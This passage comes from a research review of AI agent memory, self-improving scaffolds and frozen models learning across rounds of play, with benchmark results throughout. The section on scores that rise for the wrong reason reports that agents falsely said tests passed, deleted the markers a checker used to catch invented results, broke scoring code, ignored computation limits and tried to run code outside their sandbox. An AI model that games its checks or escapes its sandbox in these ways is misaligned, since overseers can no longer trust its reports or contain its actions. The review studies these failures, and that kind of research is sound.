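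Claude then fell from the ledge back to the earlier road. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west. The false note made this wrong explanation seem reasonable. Claude fell three times, said that it should stop going in circles, and eventually went back to an earlier city without ever reaching the next one.

Anthropic ran a consolidation pass on the same memory folder. Claude compared the notes with the records of its sessions, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. This is a single example, and a favourable one, because the session records contained the right answer. A consolidation pass can't correct a note if the records are missing or contain the same mistake.

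Consolidation can also replace details in the text loaded at the start of each session with links to them. 杨 (2026) describes other uses in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, including organising memory around a particular goal and filling gaps left by earlier sessions.

### Linked pages and ordinary search

Anthropic also used consolidation to build wikis. One experiment used about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company Anthropic had acquired. Over 128 sessions, each continuing from the last, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals.

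The agents then answered 25 questions about the files. Using the wiki alone, they met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of building and 48% after 128. Ordinary search of the files scored 53% by itself, so even the largest wiki couldn't replace it. Search and wiki together scored 54% after two sessions and 61% after 128. The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

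The wiki therefore added eight points to search, a modest improvement measured on only 25 questions. Whether it saves computation depends on how often people use it. If each building session took a million tokens, for example, the wiki would have to answer 6,400 questions before it had saved as many tokens as were used to build it.

The wiki helped more when the answer was spread across several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which required information from multiple files, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single file often contained the answer, the wiki had no clear advantage. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into 68 wiki pages totalling 203 KB, so reading the originals would have been quicker.

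Several agents sharing one memory can also destroy each other's work. For a simulated company purchase, agents building a wiki all wrote to the same table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts (72%). Anthropic had Claude study the failures and revise the instructions. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms exactly. Coverage improved, but part of the improvement may be specific to this task, since Claude used results from the same task to revise the instructions.

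### When the facts have changed

A note can be correct when the agent writes it but harmful later, once it is out of date. In *The State of Agent Memory*, Bronsdon (2026) describes how his agent told him that a vendor was still waiting for approval when he had given it a week earlier. Searching for relevant notes doesn't prevent this, because an outdated note about the vendor is just as relevant as a current one.

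*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such notes can do. In the main test, an agent repeatedly chose a tool, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. The rule reversed partway through. The researchers compared no memory, an append-only memory that keeps every note, and their own system, TEPA, which withdraws notes that new evidence contradicts.

Append-only memory worked well while the rule stayed the same, but after the rule was reversed, it succeeded on only 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for no memory and 95.0% for TEPA. Clearing the whole memory after detected failures succeeded on 79.6% but also discarded notes that were still correct.

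A simple condition shows when memory becomes worse than nothing. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated note, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from notes that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

$$\xi\eta > b.$$

If the agent retrieves an outdated note in 80% of tasks and follows it half of those times, the note causes a mistake in 40% of tasks. The other notes would have to prevent at least as many mistakes for the memory to be worth keeping. A model that checks its notes against what it observes would follow the outdated note less often (a lower $\eta$), even if its memory contained the same errors.

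TEPA estimates how reliable a note is from the number of times later evidence has supported it, $s$, or contradicted it, $f$:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA withdraws a note if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A note with eight successes would need 21 failures to fall that low, so TEPA also withdraws notes that have mostly failed recently. It keeps withdrawn notes in an archive in case they become correct again.

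The 21.0% figure doesn't show how often a current AI agent would fail, because Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of memory by testing a fixed program instead of a language model. The program could not reason about why a familiar tool had stopped working. They also gave it exact labels showing which notes concerned the same subject. In ordinary notes, it is harder to tell that "the Leeds files" and "branch 14 records" refer to the same thing.

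A separate test used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 58.3% correctly with an append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA. A simpler memory that kept only the latest value for each fact also scored 89.0%, so TEPA had no advantage when the new facts were stated directly. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4%.

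Good memory management can keep memory from harming an agent without measurably improving the agent's performance. In a test of changing user preferences, agents with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time after the preferences reversed, compared with 83.7% for agents with no memory. A version of TEPA that tested notes before using them reached 87.2%, but over the whole test it performed about the same as agents with no memory.

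### Deleting the wrong note

Removing outdated notes creates another risk. *StaleBench* (2026) compared four memory systems and found that each handled changed facts differently. One, Graphiti, correctly recorded which facts were outdated but ignored this when retrieving them. Another, ERASE, uses a language model to rewrite or delete old entries whenever new information arrives.

With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, ERASE made 56 rewrites and 135 deletions and kept at least one version of all but 1.3% of the facts. A model then answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the five entries it retrieved. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, ERASE also deleted facts that weren't in the new information. An agent with a weak model may therefore do better to mark a note as doubtful than to delete it.

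Even GLM-4.6 could correct only the notes that the system found. When new information used a short form of a name, the search often missed the older entry under the full name, so the outdated entry remained. Deletions fell from 135 to 79, and accuracy fell to 81.3%. Agents can make this failure less likely by writing full names and dates in their notes.

Sometimes an agent has the right information and still fails to apply it. In one run of Continual Learning Bench, an agent had seen three clinical studies that explained variables missing from the current study. It decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups came from "a different study schema" and gave them all the same survival estimate, a mistake that better storage wouldn't have prevented.

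### Is the original record enough?

The case for curation is strongest when the agent has too much material to read and needs to connect many parts of it. On Anthropic's merger questions, which fit this description, the wiki beat search by 14 points. Anthropic's database experiment also shows that recent models can learn a lot from their own notes, but it compared using notes with having no memory, so it doesn't show that notes are better than the full history. An earlier Anthropic result, a 39% improvement on an internal search evaluation, has a similar limitation because the test combined notes with clearing old results from the context window. Anthropic sells these memory features and ran all of these tests itself.

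Others argue that strong models need only the original logs and a way to search them. Logs contain exact details that a summary would omit, and the model can interpret them in light of the current question. The best evidence for this view is the success of the full history in Continual Learning Bench, but the model there had that history in its context, so it could notice useful details that it wouldn't have known to search for. Anthropic's experiments did test search, which worked as well as the wiki when one document held the answer, but the agents were searching other people's documents rather than records of their own work.

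Neither Continual Learning Bench nor Anthropic's experiments used a current model to compare notes, full history and log search on a task too long for the model's context window. The choice also depends on how often the agent will need the information. The billing agent might look up a strange error from the first day only once, so searching the log would be enough. But it needs the date format for every import, so a short note saves repeated searches. If the note also includes the evidence's location in the log, the agent can check it when an import fails.

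## How far can an agent improve by rewriting its own scaffold?

An agent's scaffold determines which notes the model sees at the start of a session, when to compact the history, and whether anything checks the work before the agent moves on. The scaffold is a program with some text in it, so an agent that can write code can also rewrite its scaffold. The billing agent might notice that it often skips checking the totals after an import, and add a second model call to check them every time.

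### What there is to rewrite, and how the search works

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into a system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads at every step), sub-agents for special jobs, skills and memory. Most coding agents also have a control loop that can be rewritten. It sets, for example, how many attempts the agent makes and which one it submits.

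Scaffold design can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with the Claude Code scaffold and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks.

People usually design scaffolds by trial and error. An automated search follows much the same procedure:

1. Run the current scaffold on a set of tasks and record the scores and logs.
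2. Show a model the code and some record of what went wrong, and ask it for a change.
3. Run the changed scaffold on the tasks.
4. Keep the change if the score rises, or store the new version as a possible starting point for later changes.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then test the best version on held-out tasks.

Without the held-out tasks, a lucky score can be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose a search produces 20 equally good scaffolds and tests each on 60 tasks, with an even chance of success on every task. On average, the highest score will be about 12 percentage points above the scaffold's true success rate. Scores on real tasks are less noisy, because a scaffold solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, but the bias is always upward.

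### The first self-improving scaffolds

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, the researchers could run it on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

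Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the frozen model, and $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by the quality of the code it produces for a practice task. The task was to infer a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabelled.

With GPT-4, average performance on new examples of this task rose over the first three rounds. The researchers then tested an improver taken after the fourth round on five tasks not used to develop it, and it beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 had written well-known search methods into the improver, such as keeping several good candidates and developing each one further.

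With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. The model often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly, and the next round then used the damaged improver.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) extended the search to whole agents. A "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new one and writes it as code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, then tests it and makes up to five attempts to fix any errors. The resulting agents outperformed the best human-designed ones on several comprehension and reasoning tasks, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). The meta agent can learn from the archive, but it can't get better at programming because it never changes.

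*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) removed the separate meta agent. A single coding agent solves the tasks and edits its own code, including the code it uses for editing. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proofs that are impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Its system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has only a shell and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. The system then produces 80 new agents, one per iteration.

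To make a new agent, the system picks a parent from an archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent then implements this feature in its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The most promising agents attempt another 140 tasks.

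The choice of parent depends on an agent's score $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, and the number $n_i$ of its working children. Each agent has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that have had few children. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four children, one that scores 40% and has none, and one that scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is the most likely parent, although the first has a higher score.

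Low-scoring agents stay in the archive because they can have better descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their own parents. One of the most productive changes simply let the agent replace a particular piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose the best.

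On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Much of the difference between the two Polyglot gains probably comes from selecting the agent on those 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

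| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent, and the score hardly rose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two versions in the last rows, because each cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench Verified, while the full method cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

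Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvements carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the best agent from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. The best agent from Polyglot, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred much less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.8% in that agent, compared with 35.6% in the starting agent.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

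A search keeps whatever raises the score, including ways of cheating. With a long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run its tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. Their scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A checker then looked for these markers in the model's own text, because finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

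One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the code, but it had disobeyed instructions by deleting the markers that the checker looked for. The model could still invent results, and the checker could no longer detect them. These agents couldn't see the checker's code, and this kind of cheating was more common when agents could.

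STOP produced similar cases. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, which caused the scoring code to report an accuracy of over 1,000%. At first the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on computation, so programs that ignored them scored better and were kept. In a separate test, Zelikman and colleagues generated 10,000 improvements with GPT-4 and found that 0.42% tried to run code outside the sandbox, the restricted environment the code was supposed to run in. The stated reason was usually efficiency. A warning in the code made no significant difference to how often this happened.

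A rate of 0.42% is about one in 240, so a person who asks for a single improvement probably won't see such a change. But a search that tries thousands will find several and keep any that raise the score.

### Choosing which agent to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the measures earlier systems used to choose which agents to modify with how well those agents' descendants eventually performed. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44.

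The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its family's pass rate, which is the share of attempted tasks that the agent and all its descendants have passed. Suppose one agent passed 5 of 10 tasks and its children passed 5 of 20, while another passed 4 of 10 and its children passed 14 of 20. The first agent has the better score of its own, but its family passed 33% of its tasks and the second agent's family passed 60%, so the system would usually build on the second. The choice is partly random, so families with few results can still be chosen. The family pass rate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with later success.

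The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending computation on an agent that keeps failing. It solved 56.7% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and used less than half as much processor time. Of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, one solved 53.3% and the other 50.0%, so its lead over the second-best method is only two tasks. A separate benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, provides better evidence. An agent that had evolved with GPT-5 mini matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on that benchmark when it ran on GPT-5.

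*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored higher, reaching 78.3% on the same 60 tasks. That system used a newer model, Qwen3.6, so the search method may account for little of the gain.

### Giving the model all the logs

*Meta-Harness* is simpler and has no rule for choosing which earlier scaffold to build on. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, gets a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far, and chooses what to read and what to change. In the most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours.

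Access to the full logs made a large difference. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read the full logs and 34.6% when it could see only the code and scores. Adding summaries of the logs raised the median only to 34.9%. The summaries may have left out the causes of failures, as compacted histories can.

The best scaffold scored 48.6% on held-out classification tasks. ACE, the hand-designed playbook method, scored 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. On nine datasets not used in the search, the new scaffold scored 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

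The gains on Terminal-Bench 2 were smaller. The search began with Terminus-KIRA, which people had already tuned for this benchmark, and raised its score from 74.7% to 76.4% with Opus 4.6 and from 33.7% to 37.6% with the weaker Haiku 4.5. The first gain equals one or two of the 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues also used the same tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the scaffolds for task-specific text, but this can't rule out gains from luck.

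In most of these experiments, a strong model improved a scaffold for a weaker one. *Self-Harness* (2026) tested whether models can improve their own scaffolds. MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 each looked for patterns in their failures, proposed small changes and kept only those that passed regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that worked. Held-out scores rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, but the starting scaffold was minimal and left plenty of room for improvement.

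### Improving within a single run

These searches all need tasks that the agent can restart, with a score for each attempt. An agent migrating a live billing system can't restart, so it would have to change its scaffold partway through the job.

The idea for Continual Harness came from Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which Google's Gemini models played Pokémon games on a livestream. At first, people watched the model play and rewrote its scaffold when it got stuck. In May 2025 the model became the first AI system to finish Pokémon Blue. For the next game, Yellow Legacy, the team removed the specialised sub-agents they had written and gave the model general tools for defining sub-agents, running code and editing notes. The model built its own navigation and battle helpers and finished the game on the hard setting in August. It finished Pokémon Crystal in November.

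The agent never settled on a final scaffold. Throughout Yellow Legacy, it kept changing a few components, mostly for navigation and battles. Its battle instructions grew longer, then simpler, then longer again, and at one point it reorganised them completely.

Continual Harness automates the scaffold revisions that people had made. The agent starts with the game's buttons, images of the game and a text map of the visible area. At regular intervals, the same model, prompted as a "refiner", checks the recent history for problems such as walking in circles, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It then revises the system prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory, and the game continues from the same point. Anthropic's experiment with Pokémon Red, by contrast, changed only the agent's notes.

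The table shows median results for Pokémon Emerald, where progress is the share of 31 milestones reached. For Flash, it shows the best version of Continual Harness, which started with a scaffold from an earlier run.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 13% or less, for at least as much |

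The strongest model cut its cost by about 40%, while the weakest got worse. STOP found a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A model that misunderstands why it failed will write that misunderstanding into its own instructions. Even with Pro, Continual Harness didn't quite match an expert-built scaffold with a route planner and a damage calculator, and it was weakest in long battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

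*Prime Agent* (2026) builds the same method into a general-purpose agent. It saves a version at each change, so the agent or its user can undo a bad edit.

### A test with no stated rules

Models know a lot about Pokémon from training. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, removes that advantage. Its games are new and played on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels that build on the same rules. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

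Models alone did very badly at first. The research group rednote-hilab reports launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. Karten reports in a later article, also called *Continual Harness*, that the best score on the official verified leaderboard as of 30 June 2026 was 1.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8. More capable models have come out since.

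Scaffolds did far better on the 25 public games. The table gives some of the entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

| Entry | Date (2026) | Score | Cost | What the agent builds as it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | 9 April | 43.9% | $1,406 | A file of confirmed rules |
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 | Notes and code |
| Continual Harness | 18 June | 20.5% | $774 | Prompt, memory, skills and sub-agents |
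| OPINE-World | 1 July | 78.4% | $1,040 | A simulation of the game |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 | A simulation of the game |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 | A simulation of the game |

The most successful agents write a program that simulates the game and test it against what they have seen. They can then plan inside the simulation, where trying a wrong move takes a little computation but uses no actions in the real game. People designed the control loops that encourage this, but the agent itself has to discover each game's rules and write the simulation.

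In a more controlled comparison, Karten and his colleagues ran Continual Harness and another agent, Hermes, with the same Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Hermes completed more levels (70 against 64) but scored 8.25% against Continual Harness's 20.54%, because it used about 15 times as many actions as people did on the levels it completed. Continual Harness used 1.5 times as many. Continual Harness took 62% of its actions by running skills it had saved, whereas Hermes almost never saved skills and kept rewriting similar code. Each agent played each game only once, and the two had different rules for when to stop, so the exact size of the gap between them is uncertain.

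According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation warns that public-set scores are not a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to the public games. They can do this without copying any solutions. Someone who watches an agent fail on the 25 public games, adjusts the prompt and tries again is searching for a better scaffold by hand, without testing the result on held-out tasks. The foundation holds back another 110 games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. It doesn't verify the public-set scores that developers in the community report.

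One of the foundation's own entries scored 95.3% on the public games with a scaffold that the leaderboard describes as having human intelligence built in. A score near 100% therefore shows that a model and scaffold together can play these 25 games efficiently, but not how much the agent worked out for itself or how well it would do on the other 110.

### Do the gains compound?

If a better scaffold makes the next improvement easier, progress could speed up. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence for this. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 30 points when improved agents made the modifications. When the unchanged starting agent made them all, the score rose by only 19 points and progress soon slowed. Using improved agents also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. Self-improvement thus seems to have delayed the slowdown, which is a much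 weaker effect than acceleration.

One reason is that the agents could not change the procedure for diagnosing failures or the rule for choosing parents, both of which the researchers had written. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies the fixed procedure for writing improvement instructions as a central limitation, and lets agents rewrite how they propose and make changes. Another reason may be that an agent that solves more coding tasks is only slightly better at redesigning itself, as the weak correlations in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* suggest.

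Gains can also carry over from one run to the next. On Pokémon Red, agents that began with a scaffold from an earlier run and kept revising it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than agents that started from scratch. In ARC-AGI-3, rednote-hilab gave TELL its notes from a previous run of the same game, with the solutions to specific levels removed. TELL then needed 29% fewer actions on the levels both runs completed, even though it overwrote the old notes the first time it saved anything.

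Gains from rewriting a scaffold can disappear when the model changes. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a scaffold that had evolved with Claude Opus scored 68.4 with Gemini on a set of workspace tasks, while the original scaffold scored 73.9. Further search worked better when the system also passed on a record of its earlier improvement work, both in all four tests that moved from Opus to Gemini and in all six that moved to a different dataset. A new model may benefit more from knowing why a change helped than from the change itself.

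How much an agent gains depends heavily on its starting scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points starting from an agent that couldn't edit part of a file, while *Meta-Harness* gained less than two points with Opus 4.6 starting from a scaffold that experts had already tuned. A newer model in a simple scaffold can also outperform an older model whose scaffold was improved through a long search. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solves 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the 100-line scaffold that Live-SWE-agent started from, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after two weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, but expect that harder tasks will still require parts that a model can't replace, such as external memory and independent checks.

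## How much do frozen models improve over repeated rounds of experience?

The Darwin Gödel Machine could choose which of many earlier agents to build on. An agent that learns on the job normally has only one set of notes and tools, and each revision replaces the last. Singh and colleagues measured how much frozen models improve this way over 20 or 40 rounds. Their agents played chess, 5×5 Go, 6×6 Hex (where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board), and NetHack.

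### One round of play and revision

In the harder of the two chess settings, each round went as follows:

1. The agent played 16 training games against the chess program Stockfish, set to skill levels between 1 and 8 on a scale that goes up to 20. It could read and run everything in its inventory but not change it, and it had at most 64 model calls per game.
2. Stockfish at its highest skill level rated every move the agent had made.
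3. The same model read the games, ratings and error messages, and revised the inventory.
4. A program checked that the new tools loaded and ran. If they didn't, the model could try again, up to a limit. If every attempt failed, the old inventory stayed in use.

In symbols,

$$I_{t+1} = U_M(I_t, E_t),$$

where $E_t$ is the evidence from the training games and $U_M$ is the revision that model $M$ makes. The check at the end covers only whether the tools work, not whether they improve play, so a harmful revision can pass it.

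To measure progress, the researchers tested each inventory in 24 held-out games, 12 against opponents at levels 3 to 8 and 12 at level 12, which is stronger than any opponent in training. The model never saw these games or their results when it revised the inventory. The score is the percentage of available points the agent won, with half a point for a draw.

### Large gains for some models and none for others

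In hard chess, Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in its first held-out games and averaged 73.3% over the last five rounds. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and gained about as much as Fable 5. Each first score comes from only 12 games, so chance could easily shift it by 14 points, but the three models' gains of about 36 points or more are probably real. The final seven-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be luck, as it is based on 60 games each.

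The other five models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved modestly, mainly in the easier chess setting, where its score rose from 0% to 19.0%. Several models stayed close to their first scores and a few declined, although they had the same feedback and number of chances to revise.

Models usually improved less, or less consistently, against stronger opponents than against opponents like those in training. At Go, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against familiar opponents and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. At Hex, however, GPT-5.6 Sol improved more against a stronger opponent (from 28.1% to 78.1%) than against familiar ones (from 40% to 77.5%), perhaps because good play on such a small board works against almost anyone.

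### An agent that wrote its own chess engine

Fable 5 wrote a chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, without outside libraries. It then repaired the engine after failures. When a mistake left its king under attack, it added a search for moves that get the king out of check. It also threw away winning positions by repeating them, which can end a game in a draw, so it changed how the engine treated repetition. After failing to win an endgame in which it was ahead, it gave the engine more time to search in endgames. It also wrote a helper that played several moves in one call.

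One repair dealt with the experiment's rule that a game counted as a loss if it reached 300 half-moves. The instructions for each game didn't mention this rule. After losing a game this way, Fable 5 made the engine value a draw more highly as the limit approached, from 0.6 of a pawn at half-move 170 to nine pawns at half-move 280. Twelve rounds later, in a held-out game, the engine kept the position drawn until Stockfish made a mistake, then won by checkmate on move 136.

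GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped choosing moves itself. In its first games it played by hand and lost pieces to simple captures. After one round of revision it had an engine, and it later wrote at the top of its inventory that the next player should run the engine immediately without inspecting anything. In one training game, Sol lost after an early queen move that worsened its position by about one pawn, by Stockfish's evaluation. Sol then added that move in that position to a list of moves to avoid. When the position came up again two rounds later, the engine moved a knight instead. When Singh and colleagues removed the entry, the engine went back to the queen move, so the entry caused the change, though it helps only if the same position occurs again.

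Telling both models to write an engine before their first game would probably have produced part of the gain immediately. It would not have included the later repairs, and nobody could have worked out the 300-half-move limit from knowledge of chess.

### What each point of improvement costs

Singh and colleagues call the efficiency of learning "plasticity". Over $T$ rounds, it is

$$P_T = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T},$$

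where $S_0$ and $S_T$ are the first and last held-out scores and $C_T$ is the total cost of learning up to that point. The cost is the price of all model calls for playing the training games and revising the inventory, including revisions that failed the check. An agent that gains 30 points for $500 has a plasticity of 60 points per $1,000.

If the agent spends another $500 and gains nothing, its plasticity falls to 30, although it learned just as efficiently as before while it was still improving. The researchers therefore prefer a measure that stops when most of the improvement is over. They fit an S-shaped curve to the scores,

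$$\hat{S}(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h},$$

where $A$ is the total rise, $C_{50}$ is the cost at which half of it has happened, and $h$ sets how sudden the rise is. They then find the first round at which the curve has reached 90% of its rise, and divide the gain so far by the cost so far. With $A = 50$, $C_{50} = \$100$ and $h = 2$, the curve reaches 90% at $300, because $300^2/(300^2+100^2) = 0.9$. The gain is then 45 points, and the plasticity to saturation is $45/0.3 = 150$ points per $1,000. If the gain at the 90% point is below 10 points, the measure is set at zero. Since the curve can't fall, a model that got worse also receives a zero.

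Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average plasticity, although Fable 5 reached the highest score. Sol's plasticity advantage disappeared in NetHack, where the agents ran in Claude Code or Codex. In each of 40 revision rounds, they played ten new games and then reviewed all ten. The table compares average NetHack scores in the first three rounds with those in the last five.

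| Model | Plasticity in board games (points per $1,000) | NetHack, early | NetHack, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 | about 570 | about 420 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | about 210 | about 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 2,019 | 5,831 |
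| Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | about 680 | about 800 |

Only Opus 5.5 showed a reliable rise in NetHack, but its scores varied a lot. In round 10 it averaged 9,015, with its three best games out of ten supplying 69% of the total. Each model had only one lineage. The ten games also changed from round to round, so some of the change in scores reflects easier or harder games. The other models ran in earlier versions of the scaffold than Opus 5.5 did.

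The amount of code an agent had built up was a poor predictor of its score. By round 10, Opus 5 had 8,237 lines of tool code and Opus 5.5 had 2,713, but Opus 5's average score on the same ten games was only 1,919.

Plasticity also depends on what companies charge. If a provider halved its prices, its model's plasticity would double without any change in how the model learns. A model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, however well it learns.

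### Why agents failed with their tools to hand

Singh and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to examine the failures in the board games. For each bad decision, it judged whether anything in the inventory addressed the problem and, based on the execution logs, whether the agent had used it.

Some models hardly used what they had saved. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna used no artifact in about 98% of the decisions for which it had a relevant one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 87%. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 2–6%. Across models and games, greater use of saved artifacts correlated with greater improvement. The correlation doesn't prove that making Luna use its tools would help, because an agent may ignore tools that don't work.

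Using artifacts often did not guarantee a high score either. Opus 4.8 used its artifacts about as often as Fable 5 did but scored far lower. In Go, the share of relevant decisions in which Opus 4.8 used an artifact without an identified failure rose from about 60% to 93%, while its score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%. An agent can still lose if its tool's advice is acceptable on most moves but poor on the few that decide the game.

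The models that used their artifacts most made fewer mistakes, about 0.16 per relevant decision compared with 0.38 for the others. Between 83% and 99% of the mistakes by these high-use models happened while a relevant artifact was in use. Better search for saved tools would therefore help them little, and improving the tools' content or how the agent applies them is more promising.

A correct lesson in the inventory can still have no effect. From round 5 onwards, GPT-5.5's notes and code included a rule against an early capture that loses a knight. But its code looked up moves in a list of prepared openings before running those checks, so in round 20 it still played the capture and lost the game. GPT-5.6 Luna saved a bad lesson. After losing games by running out of model calls, it wrote notes advising later players to save calls by copying the first move in the list of legal moves. In one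 game, it followed this advice until it was checkmated.

### Experience or extra computation?

A model that used Fable 5's learning budget to work on a chess engine without playing a game might have become nearly as strong. Singh and colleagues propose two experiments that they did not run. The first would give a model the same budget for revision but no feedback from games, to separate the effect of experience from that of computation. The second would make controlled comparisons of players and inventories, which could show whether a good inventory helps a different player.

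*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 difficult tasks, with repeated feedback from hidden tests. Agents did better in one continuous run than in independent restarts. Restarts also provide extra attempts, but each begins without the earlier experience, so something the agents learned or built during the continuous run must have helped.

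Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

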